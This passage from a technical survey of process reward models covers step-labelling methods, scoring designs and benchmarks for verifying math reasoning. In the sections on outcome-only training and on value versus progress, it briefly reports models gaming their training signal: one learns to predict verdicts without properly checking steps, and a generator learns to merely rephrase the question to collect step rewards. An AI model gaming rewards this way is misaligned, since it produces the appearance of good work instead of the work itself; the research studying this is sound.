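where MC(s) is the share of completions from s that succeed, len(r) is the length of r in tokens, and the constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A wrong 500-token completion scores 0.83 if 7 of 8 completions from the same point succeeded, but only 0.49 if 1 of 8 did. A separate bonus favours partial solutions that the search has rarely visited.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Luo and colleagues aimed to divide each solution into about 16 pieces. With that many pieces, binary search alone would need about a quarter as many completions as the step-by-step method, so most of the difference probably comes from reusing completions.

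OmegaPRM produced 1.5 million step labels, which were used to train a PRM. Using this PRM to weight votes among 64 solutions from Gemini Pro scored 69.4% on MATH500, compared with 67.2% for a plain vote and 67.6% for a vote weighted by a PRM trained on PRM800K. Most of the gain over the model's single-attempt score of 51%, which the paper emphasises, came from voting. OmegaPRM needs problems with known answers, so it does not directly extend to open-ended tasks.

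### Model judges and consensus filtering

A general language model can also read a solution and mark each step. The judge doesn't need an answer key and can check a whole solution with far less generated text than dozens of completions would require. However, its labels are limited by its own reasoning ability, and it may accept the same plausible mistakes that the generator makes.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who develop the Qwen models at Alibaba, compared these sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs with 7 billion weights on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error. The F1 score on this test is the harmonic mean of how often a PRM finds the exact first error in a faulty solution and how often it passes a correct one. A PRM that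 passes everything therefore scores zero.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
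| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The human labels did best overall with the fewest samples. They covered only MATH problems, yet also gave the best results on the two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The judge's labels and the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels are easier to compare because both used the same solutions. The Monte Carlo labels did better than the judge's on the easy problems in GSM8K but much worse on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels passed only 41% of correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 97%. One would expect this if many completions from correct steps on hard problems had failed.

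The order reversed when each PRM chose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven test sets. Average accuracy was 65.9% with the team's Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. These small differences may arise because the test counts only final answers, and Monte Carlo labels measure how likely a solution is to reach the right one.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filtering removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on the rest did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

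Agreement is informative because the two sources tend to fail for different reasons. Completions can repair an error or fail on a hard problem, while a judge can misread a step. Suppose each source finds the right position 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and wrong guesses fall evenly on five other positions. Both are right 49% of the time, and both make the same wrong guess only 1.8% of the time. Keeping only the solutions where they agree would retain 51% of the total, and the position would be right in 96% of those. Real mistakes are less independent, since a confusing problem can mislead both sources, and filtering may also discard many of the hard cases that a PRM could learn most from.

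The team's final 7-billion-weight PRM, trained on a larger dataset filtered in this way, reached an average F1 of 73.5. It outperformed the judge that had helped label its training data, the general model Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself.

Filtering also changed how soft and hard labels compared. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between them before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterwards. They argue that soft labels make right and wrong steps harder to tell apart, because many correct steps get a score below 1. They also tried requiring more than one successful completion for a positive hard label, and results got worse as the requirement rose. Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels worked better. Their model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on their own small test set, compared with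 63.3% for hard labels. The advantage of hard labels may therefore depend on removing the noisiest data first.

### Formal tools

For some problems, software can check each step exactly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes FoVer, which uses two such tools to label steps. For logic problems, it uses Z3, a program that can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The checker was originally set up for whole solutions, so FoVer rewrites each step as a separate logic problem and tests it. For mathematics, FoVer uses Isabelle, a proof checker, and a small language model translates problems at the level of GSM8K into formal statements.

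An earlier project, *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), takes labels from the compiler for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The compiler reports where a proof first fails, and each step is labeled accordingly. For comparison, the project also trained a verifier using the same label for every step in a proof, based only on whether the whole proof compiled.

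These labels need no human judgment of each step, and a lucky recovery later in the solution cannot change them. They can still be wrong about the original problem if the translation is inaccurate. For example, if the translation keeps only the numbers, the first step of Solution B, 2 bags + 2 apples = 4 apples, becomes 2 + 2 = 4, which a formal tool would accept. The method also covers only problems that a program or model can state formally.

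### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

A model can also learn to check steps without being given any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPS, a method that trains a language model to reason about a solution, mark each step, and then decide whether the whole solution is right. The model gets a reward of 1 if this verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. It writes several assessments of each solution, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. If careful checking leads to better verdicts, the model should learn to check more carefully.

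Fan and colleagues support this idea with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side measures how much information the written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what is already in R, the information available to the model before it starts reasoning. D is whether the solution is right, and H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D before any reasoning. H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e, where P_e is the error rate of the verdicts. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if every step label were known. If H(D | R) is 0.9 bits, P_e is 10%, and H(D | Y, R) is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of this information about the step labels. The inequality does not guarantee that the step labels the model writes down are correct.

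With only 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the average ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. The Qwen team's largest PRM, which has 72 billion weights, scored 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 as a prompted judge. The base model accounts for some of the lead over older PRMs. In a fairer comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 77.7 with TIPS and 61.7 with a recent method based on Monte Carlo labels.

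Nearly all of the gain from training depended on the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the model give only the labels, training improved its F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Writing out the reasoning made its responses about 38 times as long, so each check took far more computation.

The model can also learn to predict the verdict without checking the steps properly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the responses start to get shorter. Solutions that reach the right answer by luck cause a related problem. If the outcome label comes from the answer key, a model that rejects Solution B because it spots the error earns no reward.

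Gains were smaller on tasks where a model uses tools or searches for information. For three models, accuracy at finding the first error rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points. Attempts at these tasks often fail because the model never took a necessary action, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

### Unsupervised labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without both step labels and known answers. Their method, uPRM, inserts a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and reads off the probabilities that a language model gives to these signs. For a possible first error at step j, the score is

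S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σₜ<ⱼ log p⁺ₜ,

where p⁺ₜ and p⁻ₜ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. If no step is wrong, the score is the sum of log p⁺ₜ over all the steps.

For Solution C, suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 90% after the first step and 30% after the second. The probability of an error is then 10% at step 1 and 90% × 70% = 63% at step 2, and the probability of no error is 90% × 30% = 27%. The best guess is an error at step 2, which is correct.

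uPRM scores several marked solutions together, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples when it judges the later ones. It then trains a PRM, built from the same model, to choose error positions that get a high joint score. One difficulty is that the score can become very high when every solution has its error at the same position, whether or not that is true, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a similar PRM trained on human labels.

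On ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 was 58.3 for GSM8K, 52.6 for MATH, 42.7 for OlympiadBench and 39.8 for Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 for the same language model when it scored each solution separately. When choosing among eight solutions, uPRM averaged 60.1%, while the supervised PRMs ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. Scores this close are weak evidence of which PRM is better at finding errors, and Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may lag behind the best supervised ones at this.

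The training data also depended partly on human judgment. uPRM learned from the solutions in PRM800K with the labels removed, but OpenAI had chosen most of those solutions using an answer key and a PRM trained on human labels. A larger concern is that the training signal comes from the model's own judgments. Scoring solutions together can make those judgments more consistent, but if the model reliably accepts a certain kind of mistake, nothing in the training corrects it.

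## How a model scores a step, and what the score means

Developers with step labels must still choose how a PRM will produce its scores. A discriminative PRM, the most common kind, reads a solution and outputs a number after each step without generating text. A generative PRM writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Some scorers don't need step labels because they learn from final answers and use what they learn to score partial solutions.

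### Discriminative PRMs

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a raw score to every possible next token. To build a discriminative PRM, developers can replace this layer with a scoring head, a small layer that outputs a single number z. At the end of step t, the PRM converts this number into a score between 0 and 1:

rₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ)).

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for an ORM but applies it to every labelled step. If yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss over T steps is

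L = −(1/T) Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)].

Suppose a PRM gives the two steps of Solution C scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The first step is correct and adds 0.11 to the sum, and the second is wrong and adds 0.22. If the PRM had given the second step 0.9 as well, that step would have added 2.3.

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict each step's label as a single token after the step, instead of adding a scoring head. With two label tokens, this is equivalent to using a scoring head. If the tokens' raw scores are a and b, the first token's share of their combined probability is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), which equals σ(a − b). *RelPRM* (2026), which scores steps of reasoning about images, still uses this formula and the same loss.

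A discriminative PRM takes little compute to run because it scores all the steps in one pass over the finished solution. The model's computation at each position uses only the text up to that point, so the score for step 2 doesn't take step 3 into account, even when step 3 reveals a mistake in step 2. Zheng and colleagues mention one attempt to fix this, BiPRM, which also processes the steps in reverse order.

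Some developers train on pairs of steps instead, so the PRM learns only which step in each pair is better. The loss for a pair is −log σ(f(u) − f(v)), where f is the raw score, u is the better step and v is the worse one. Adding 5 to every raw score does not change this loss, so the scores can rank steps but do not give the probability that a step is correct.

### Generative PRMs

A generative PRM answers a question such as "Is this step correct?" in words. A program reads the probabilities of the two possible answers and computes

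r = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

A generative PRM's score for a step can be calculated by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 72% and "no" has 8%, the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. A generative PRM that answers immediately works much like a discriminative one. If it writes a critique first, it can redo a calculation or test a claim and use the result in its verdict.

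Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues built ThinkPRM by training reasoning models on 1,000 critiques (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025). Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K. The researchers kept a critique only if it judged every step, agreed with all the human labels and was no longer than 4,096 tokens. The 1,000 critiques cover about 8,100 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 that the researchers used to train a discriminative PRM for comparison.

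Part of the benefit came from teaching the models to give a usable verdict. Without this training, a 14-billion-weight reasoning model failed to give one on 13% of solutions to OlympiadBench problems and 19% of solutions to Omni-MATH problems. It sometimes repeated itself endlessly or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Training cut these failures to about 2% on both sets and raised F1 from 72.8 to 87.3 on OlympiadBench and from 67.8 to 85.7 on Omni-MATH. These scores appear to be based on one yes-or-no verdict per solution, which is easier than finding the first error, so they are not comparable with the other ProcessBench scores in this report.

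ThinkPRM also outperformed the discriminative PRM built from the same model, by up to 8 F1 points. When the two chose among solutions outside mathematics, ThinkPRM led by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the 8% lead is about seven questions.

ThinkPRM needed few step labels, but they still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a version on 128,000 critiques, chosen only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. It did substantially worse than a version trained on 65,000 critiques that matched the human labels at every step.

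*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added code to the critique. For each step, the PRM writes an analysis and a short Python script, a program runs the script, and the PRM reads the output before it answers yes or no. Its 23,000 training examples are all based on MATH problems, with labels on which Monte Carlo completions and a model judge agreed.

GenPRM, with 7 billion weights, reached an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the same data to answer without a critique scored 60.0. Most of the difference came from the written analysis. With eight critiques per step, the full method scored 80.5, a version with only the analysis scored 78.8, and a version with only code and its output scored 69.6.

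### Spending more time on checking

A discriminative PRM always uses the same amount of compute on a given solution. A generative PRM can write several critiques and average their scores, which raised GenPRM's F1 from 75.2 with one critique to 80.5 with eight. The F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 57.3 to 63.4.

Averaging also makes the scores more informative. Once a critique has concluded that a step is wrong, the model is almost certain to answer "no", so single scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, as Khalifa and colleagues observed. If three of four critiques accept a step with scores near 1 and the fourth rejects it with a score near 0, the average is about 0.75.

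A PRM can also be made to recheck its critique. Khalifa and colleagues did this by inserting phrases such as "Let me double check" for up to three extra rounds. On 200 problems, ThinkPRM benefited more from the extra checking than an untrained judge, whose F1 fell after 16,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, writing separate critiques worked about as well as rechecking one, and sometimes slightly better. The gains soon levelled off, and eight critiques were little better than four for choosing among solutions.

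The tokens used for checking could instead be used to generate more solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that when computation was limited, sampling more solutions and taking a plain vote worked better than checking solutions with GenPRM. GenPRM did better only when there was enough computation to sample more solutions and check them too.

In longer critiques, an early judgment can affect later ones. Once ThinkPRM had called one step wrong, it became more likely to call later steps wrong too. This can be reasonable when those steps depend on the error, but if the early objection is mistaken, it can make the later judgments wrong as well.

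### Scoring partial solutions from outcomes alone

In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) showed that a model can learn to score partial solutions using only the correctness of final answers. They labeled every step of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, then trained a model to predict that label after each step.

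These labels look crude because they mark correct steps as 0 whenever the solution goes wrong later. But suppose the same partial solution appears in ten samples, three of which end in the right answer. If the model gives it a score v, the total squared error is

3(1 − v)² + 7v²,

which is smallest at v = 0.3. The best prediction is the share of samples that succeeded, so the model learns to estimate the partial solution's value. Cross-entropy loss has the same minimum. In practice, long partial solutions rarely repeat word for word, and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

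The implicit PRM, proposed by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, also learns only from outcomes but has no scoring head. It compares two copies of a language model. The reference copy stays fixed, and training adjusts the other so that the reward

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

is high for solutions y with right answers and low for the rest. Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference copies give to the text of the solution, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in the experiments.

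The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. Each term is the reward for that step:

rₜ = β log [π(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)],

where y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the steps before step t. If the trained copy gives a step twice the probability that the reference copy does, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If it gives the step a fifth of the probability, the reward is about −0.08.

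Adding up the rewards so far gives a total qₜ, which Yuan and colleagues relate to the reward for the finished solution:

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)].

The average E is over all the ways the reference copy might finish the solution. The equation holds because exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y). Weighting each ending by its probability under the reference copy cancels that same probability in the denominator. This leaves the ratio for the steps so far, multiplied by the sum of the trained copy's probabilities for all endings, which is 1.

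In this sense qₜ reflects possible endings, much like a value, but it gives extra weight to the best ones. With β = 0.05 and two equally likely endings worth 0 and 0.2, qₜ is 0.166, while their ordinary average is 0.1. The equation also holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the rewards track correct answers, which depends on the training.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH500 problems from three generators. Their best version averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for their reproduction of Math-Shepherd and 49.1% for the best existing open PRMs they tried. A simpler implicit PRM averaged 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as this simpler version. The simpler version beat a plain vote only when the researchers used its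 scores to weight the votes.

Implicit PRMs seem much worse at finding mistakes. Zhao and colleagues list two with F1 scores of about 31 on ProcessBench, compared with 75.2 for their own model. Training can also make the copy much worse at solving problems. The version that was best at choosing solutions solved only 25.8% of MATH500 problems, down from 45.2% before training, so a developer would need to keep the original model as the generator.

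### Reading the generator's internal states

PRMs usually read the text of a solution, but the generator has already processed that text while writing it. At each position, the generator computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), short for hidden-state reward model, collects the hidden state at the end of each step and passes the sequence to a small network with about 2 million weights.

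Although it reads the solution step by step, HSRM gives only one score for the whole solution, so it is not a PRM in the usual sense. It learns from final answers. For each pair of a right solution i and a wrong solution j to the same problem, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where s is the score. The loss is 0.13 when the right solution leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM by having it choose the best of eight solutions to each problem, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four sets of mathematics problems. It matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million weights in 15 of the 16 combinations. On GSM8K it came close to a PRM with 7 billion weights while using roughly 100,000 times less computation per solution. The larger PRM did better on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

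HSRM's advantage came from the hidden states. On GSM8K with the smallest generator, HSRM chose a correct answer 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a similarly small network that read the text instead. Using only the last hidden state gave 86.1%, so most of the useful information was available at the end of the solution.

HSRM scored reasoning models' solutions more accurately when it ignored the long chain of thought. With Qwen3-4B, it ranked a right solution above a wrong one 67% of the time when it read the whole chain and 88% when it read only the final write-up. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of the chain may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. HSRM needs the generator's internals, which companies that sell access to a model do not usually provide.

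### Correctness, value and progress

Two PRMs can give the same step very different scores without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. A PRM trained on human labels mainly estimates correctness, meaning whether the step is right given what came before. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels or copied outcome labels learns to estimate value. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that researchers use the name PRM for both kinds of model.

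Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for a third measure, progress, which is the change in value that a step causes:

A = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step),

where Q is the probability of reaching the right answer. A step that raises this probability from 30% to 50% has a progress of +20 points.

The Game of 24 shows how the three can disagree. The player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. Suppose a generator that never backtracks has a 60% chance of success, and consider four possible next lines. All the percentages are made up for illustration, except the zero.

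| Next line | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 6 = 24, leaving 1, 1 and 24 | Yes | 95% | +35 points |
| The numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6 | Yes | 60% | 0 |
| 4 × 6 = 26 | No | 50% | −10 points |
| 4 + 6 = 10, leaving 1, 1 and 10 | Yes | 0% | −60 points |

A step that only repeats the numbers is correct but useless. Its value depends entirely on the position before it, so the same line could score 99% on an easy problem. When Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward steps by their value to a strong model, the generator learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Scoring steps by progress gives such a step no credit. Human labels can also distinguish it, as the neutral label in PRM800K does. The labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, have a similar category for correct but redundant steps.

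The line 4 × 6 = 26 is wrong, so a measure of correctness should reject it. Its value can still be fairly high, because the generator may notice the error and fix it. The correction is harder to score, because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error and a PRM trained on them isn't taught how to score what follows. Under the rules in *VersaPRM*, a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good. The choice of how to score corrections matters more for reasoning models, which often correct themselves.

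The sum 4 + 6 = 10 is correct arithmetic but leads to a dead end, because 1, 1 and 10 cannot make 24. A PRM that checks only correctness would not penalize this step. Value and progress scores would both reveal the problem, although the drop in value would be smaller for a generator that could go back and start again. This helps explain why value scores worked well in Yu and colleagues' Game of 24 experiments. Their generator solved 78.7% of the puzzles when value scores guided its steps, compared with 11.7% using a vote over 100 complete attempts.

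The best measure depends on the purpose. Checking that a derivation is sound requires knowing whether each step is correct, which a high value does not establish. When a program chooses which partial solution to continue, it matters more whether that solution can still succeed.

### Whose progress?

Value and progress depend on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues recommend using a separate model, which they call the prover, instead of the generator. A very weak prover almost always fails, whether it starts before or after the step, and a very strong one almost always succeeds. In both cases progress is close to zero, so it barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

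One way to make a stronger prover is to give the generator K tries and count a success if any of them is right. Its chance of success is the generator's coverage over K tries, 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a step raises Q from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 points. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 76%, a gain of 42 points, so the step stands out more. With K = 32, it rises from 97% to almost 100%, and the gain shrinks to about 3 points.

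In tests with a 2-billion-weight generator, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. A weaker prover can also be more useful than a stronger one. For a 27-billion-weight generator, measuring progress with a 9-billion-weight model gave better results than measuring it with the generator itself.

Setlur and colleagues scored each step by Q + αA, where Q is the step's value for the generator, A is its progress for the prover, and α sets how much progress counts. They included Q because a search guided by progress alone could favor a step that greatly improves a hopeless position but still leaves it nearly hopeless.

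GenPRM's training labels use a related measure, the ratio of the chance of success after a step to the chance before it. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 for a positive label gave an F1 of 72.3, and lowering the threshold to 0.8 raised it to 75.2. This is probably because many correct steps are routine and leave the chance of success unchanged, so random variation in the completions would push some of their estimated ratios just below 1.

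### Exact checking with Lean

For a formal proof, software can check correctness exactly instead of estimating it. The proof language Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established. It always rejects 4 × 6 = 26, so that error cannot remain in a finished proof. The checking program must also reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for missing steps or add new axioms.

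Lean checks whether a step is correct, but it doesn't measure the step's value or progress. Suppose the task is to prove the statement "1 = 2 or 1 = 1". Proving either half is enough, so Lean allows a proof to begin by choosing the first half. That step is valid, but it leaves 1 = 2 to be proved, which is impossible. Lean also accepts true statements that contribute nothing to the proof. A program searching for proofs therefore needs a way to estimate which steps are promising.

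Exact checking requires someone to state the problem in Lean, using definitions from a library or writing their own. The statement also has to cover the whole question. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number with some property. If the theorem includes only the claim that 12 has the property, Lean could accept 12 even when 15 has it too. The theorem must also include the claim that no larger number has it.

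The generator must write a proof in enough detail for Lean to check. Lean cannot check a numerical answer with a few lines of explanation, although that is enough for most mathematics tests. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem as stated, but the idea behind a rejected proof may still be right, because the generator may have skipped a detail that a mathematician would consider obvious or used the wrong name for a known result. Many questions outside mathematics and programming, such as whether a diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms, have no agreed formal statement.

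## How well step scorers find wrong steps

The most direct test of a PRM uses solutions in which people have located the mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 such solutions, and many later papers report a score on them. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or classify every step as correct, and steps after the first error aren't scored.

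### ProcessBench

The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, half of which end in the right answer. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution and could consult a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts gave the same verdict.

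Even experts had trouble judging solutions to the harder problems. Among the solutions the researchers kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. The labels for the olympiad problems are therefore less certain. The test also leaves out many of the solutions that are hard to judge.

If E is a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and C is its accuracy on correct ones, its F1 score is

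F1 = 2EC / (E + C).

The PRM that the researchers trained on PRM800K had E = 29.8% and C = 86.1% on Omni-MATH, so its F1 was 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 / 115.9 = 44.3. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had E = 4.0% and C = 95.0%. Its F1 was only 7.7 because it missed nearly every error, whereas the ordinary average of E and C would be 49.5%. A PRM gets no credit for rejecting a faulty solution at the wrong step.

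PRMs did poorly in the first results, from December 2024. The best existing open PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, averaged 42.1, scoring 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on Omni-MATH. General language models prompted to find the first error did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. These models could work through a step in writing before judging it, which the PRMs could not.

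### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to find out which kinds of mistake PRMs miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert particular errors, such as contradicting an earlier step, leaving out a necessary condition or using a theorem that does not apply. The test has 6,216 problems, 83,456 step labels and nine categories, one of which contains only correct alternative solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct.

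The main measure, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. F1 here is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the scores are not comparable with those from ProcessBench. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and an early reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, and the Qwen team's largest PRM scored 68.2.

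Many PRMs accepted too many wrong steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, for example, recognised 95.0% of correct steps but only 13.0% of wrong ones. PRMs were also bad at spotting redundant steps. The Qwen team's largest PRM scored 50.4 on these, compared with an average of 73.9 on mistakes of fact and logic. This gap is partly a matter of definition, because a redundant step can be correct. Developers who train on PRM800K often count the steps it labels neutral as correct, so their PRMs learn to accept such steps.

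### Proofs by stronger models

Errors that a model inserts on request may differ from those it makes on its own. ProcessBench contains natural errors, but its solutions come from fairly weak models and mostly end in a short answer. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent competition problems, most of which required a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

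The Qwen team's largest PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task here. GPT-5 scored 69.7. Nearly all the weak verifiers failed by accepting almost every step. One solution proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs. The experts rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the scores. When Pandit and colleagues had models label every step instead of naming only the first error, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A difference of a few points between scores in two papers may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the models.

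Longer reasoning also helped the open model gpt-oss-120B judge individual steps, raising its score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely changed its score. GenPRM, by contrast, improved on ProcessBench when its developers averaged eight critiques.

Voting helps little if most of the judgments miss the same flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which covers advanced proofs, describes a stricter rule that accepts a proof only if all eight independent checks accept it. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, independently of the others. A majority of the eight will spot it only 6% of the time, but at least one will 94% of the time. False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, the strict rule rejects 34% of correct proofs.

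### Scores in 2026

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares recent commercial models with small verifiers trained for the paper. To create the training data, a language model wrote each proof step in both ordinary language and Lean. Lean checked the formal version, and the result became the label for the ordinary one. A second model tried to filter out failures caused only by the formal wording. The trained verifiers read ordinary language and do not use Lean.

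The table gives F1 for ProcessBench. For Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs for olympiad problems, it gives the average of the percentage of sound proofs accepted and the percentage of faulty proofs rejected. A verifier that accepts everything would score 50 on this average.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
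| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean-based labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

None of these models beat the 87.9 that o1-mini scored on ProcessBench in 2024. FlexiVe, a trained verifier, also fell short. Its scores on the four parts, listed in the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), average 86.3. The 2026 commercial models are far better at mathematics than o1-mini, so the plateau is probably due more to the test than to the models. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the two sets of researchers used different instructions.

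ProcessBench also no longer separates good verifiers from very good ones. A model with 4 billion weights trained on PRM800K scored within two points of the best Claude model on ProcessBench. But on the olympiad proofs, it scored 28 points below Fable 5.1 and did little better than a verifier that accepts everything.

Step labels also differ because they use different definitions of an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas the Lean-based labels mark the first step that lacks one. A verifier trained on the stricter labels may flag a true but unexplained step and lose credit on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this explains most of their verifier's weak score, but they have not tested this directly. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the labelled error rose from 158 to 379.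 Some of those early flags may be wrong, since the Lean-based labels also contain errors. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound.

Other work also supports using general models as judges. *Cliff* (2026) found that strong models could reliably locate the first error in a wrong solution. It also found that Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B agreed well with human experts, even though they were noticeably worse at solving the problems. Among PRMs, good step labels matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the Qwen team's PRM, trained on a large set of labelled steps, did best overall in its ProcessBench comparison, while a PRM trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

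### Why best-of-N is a misleading test

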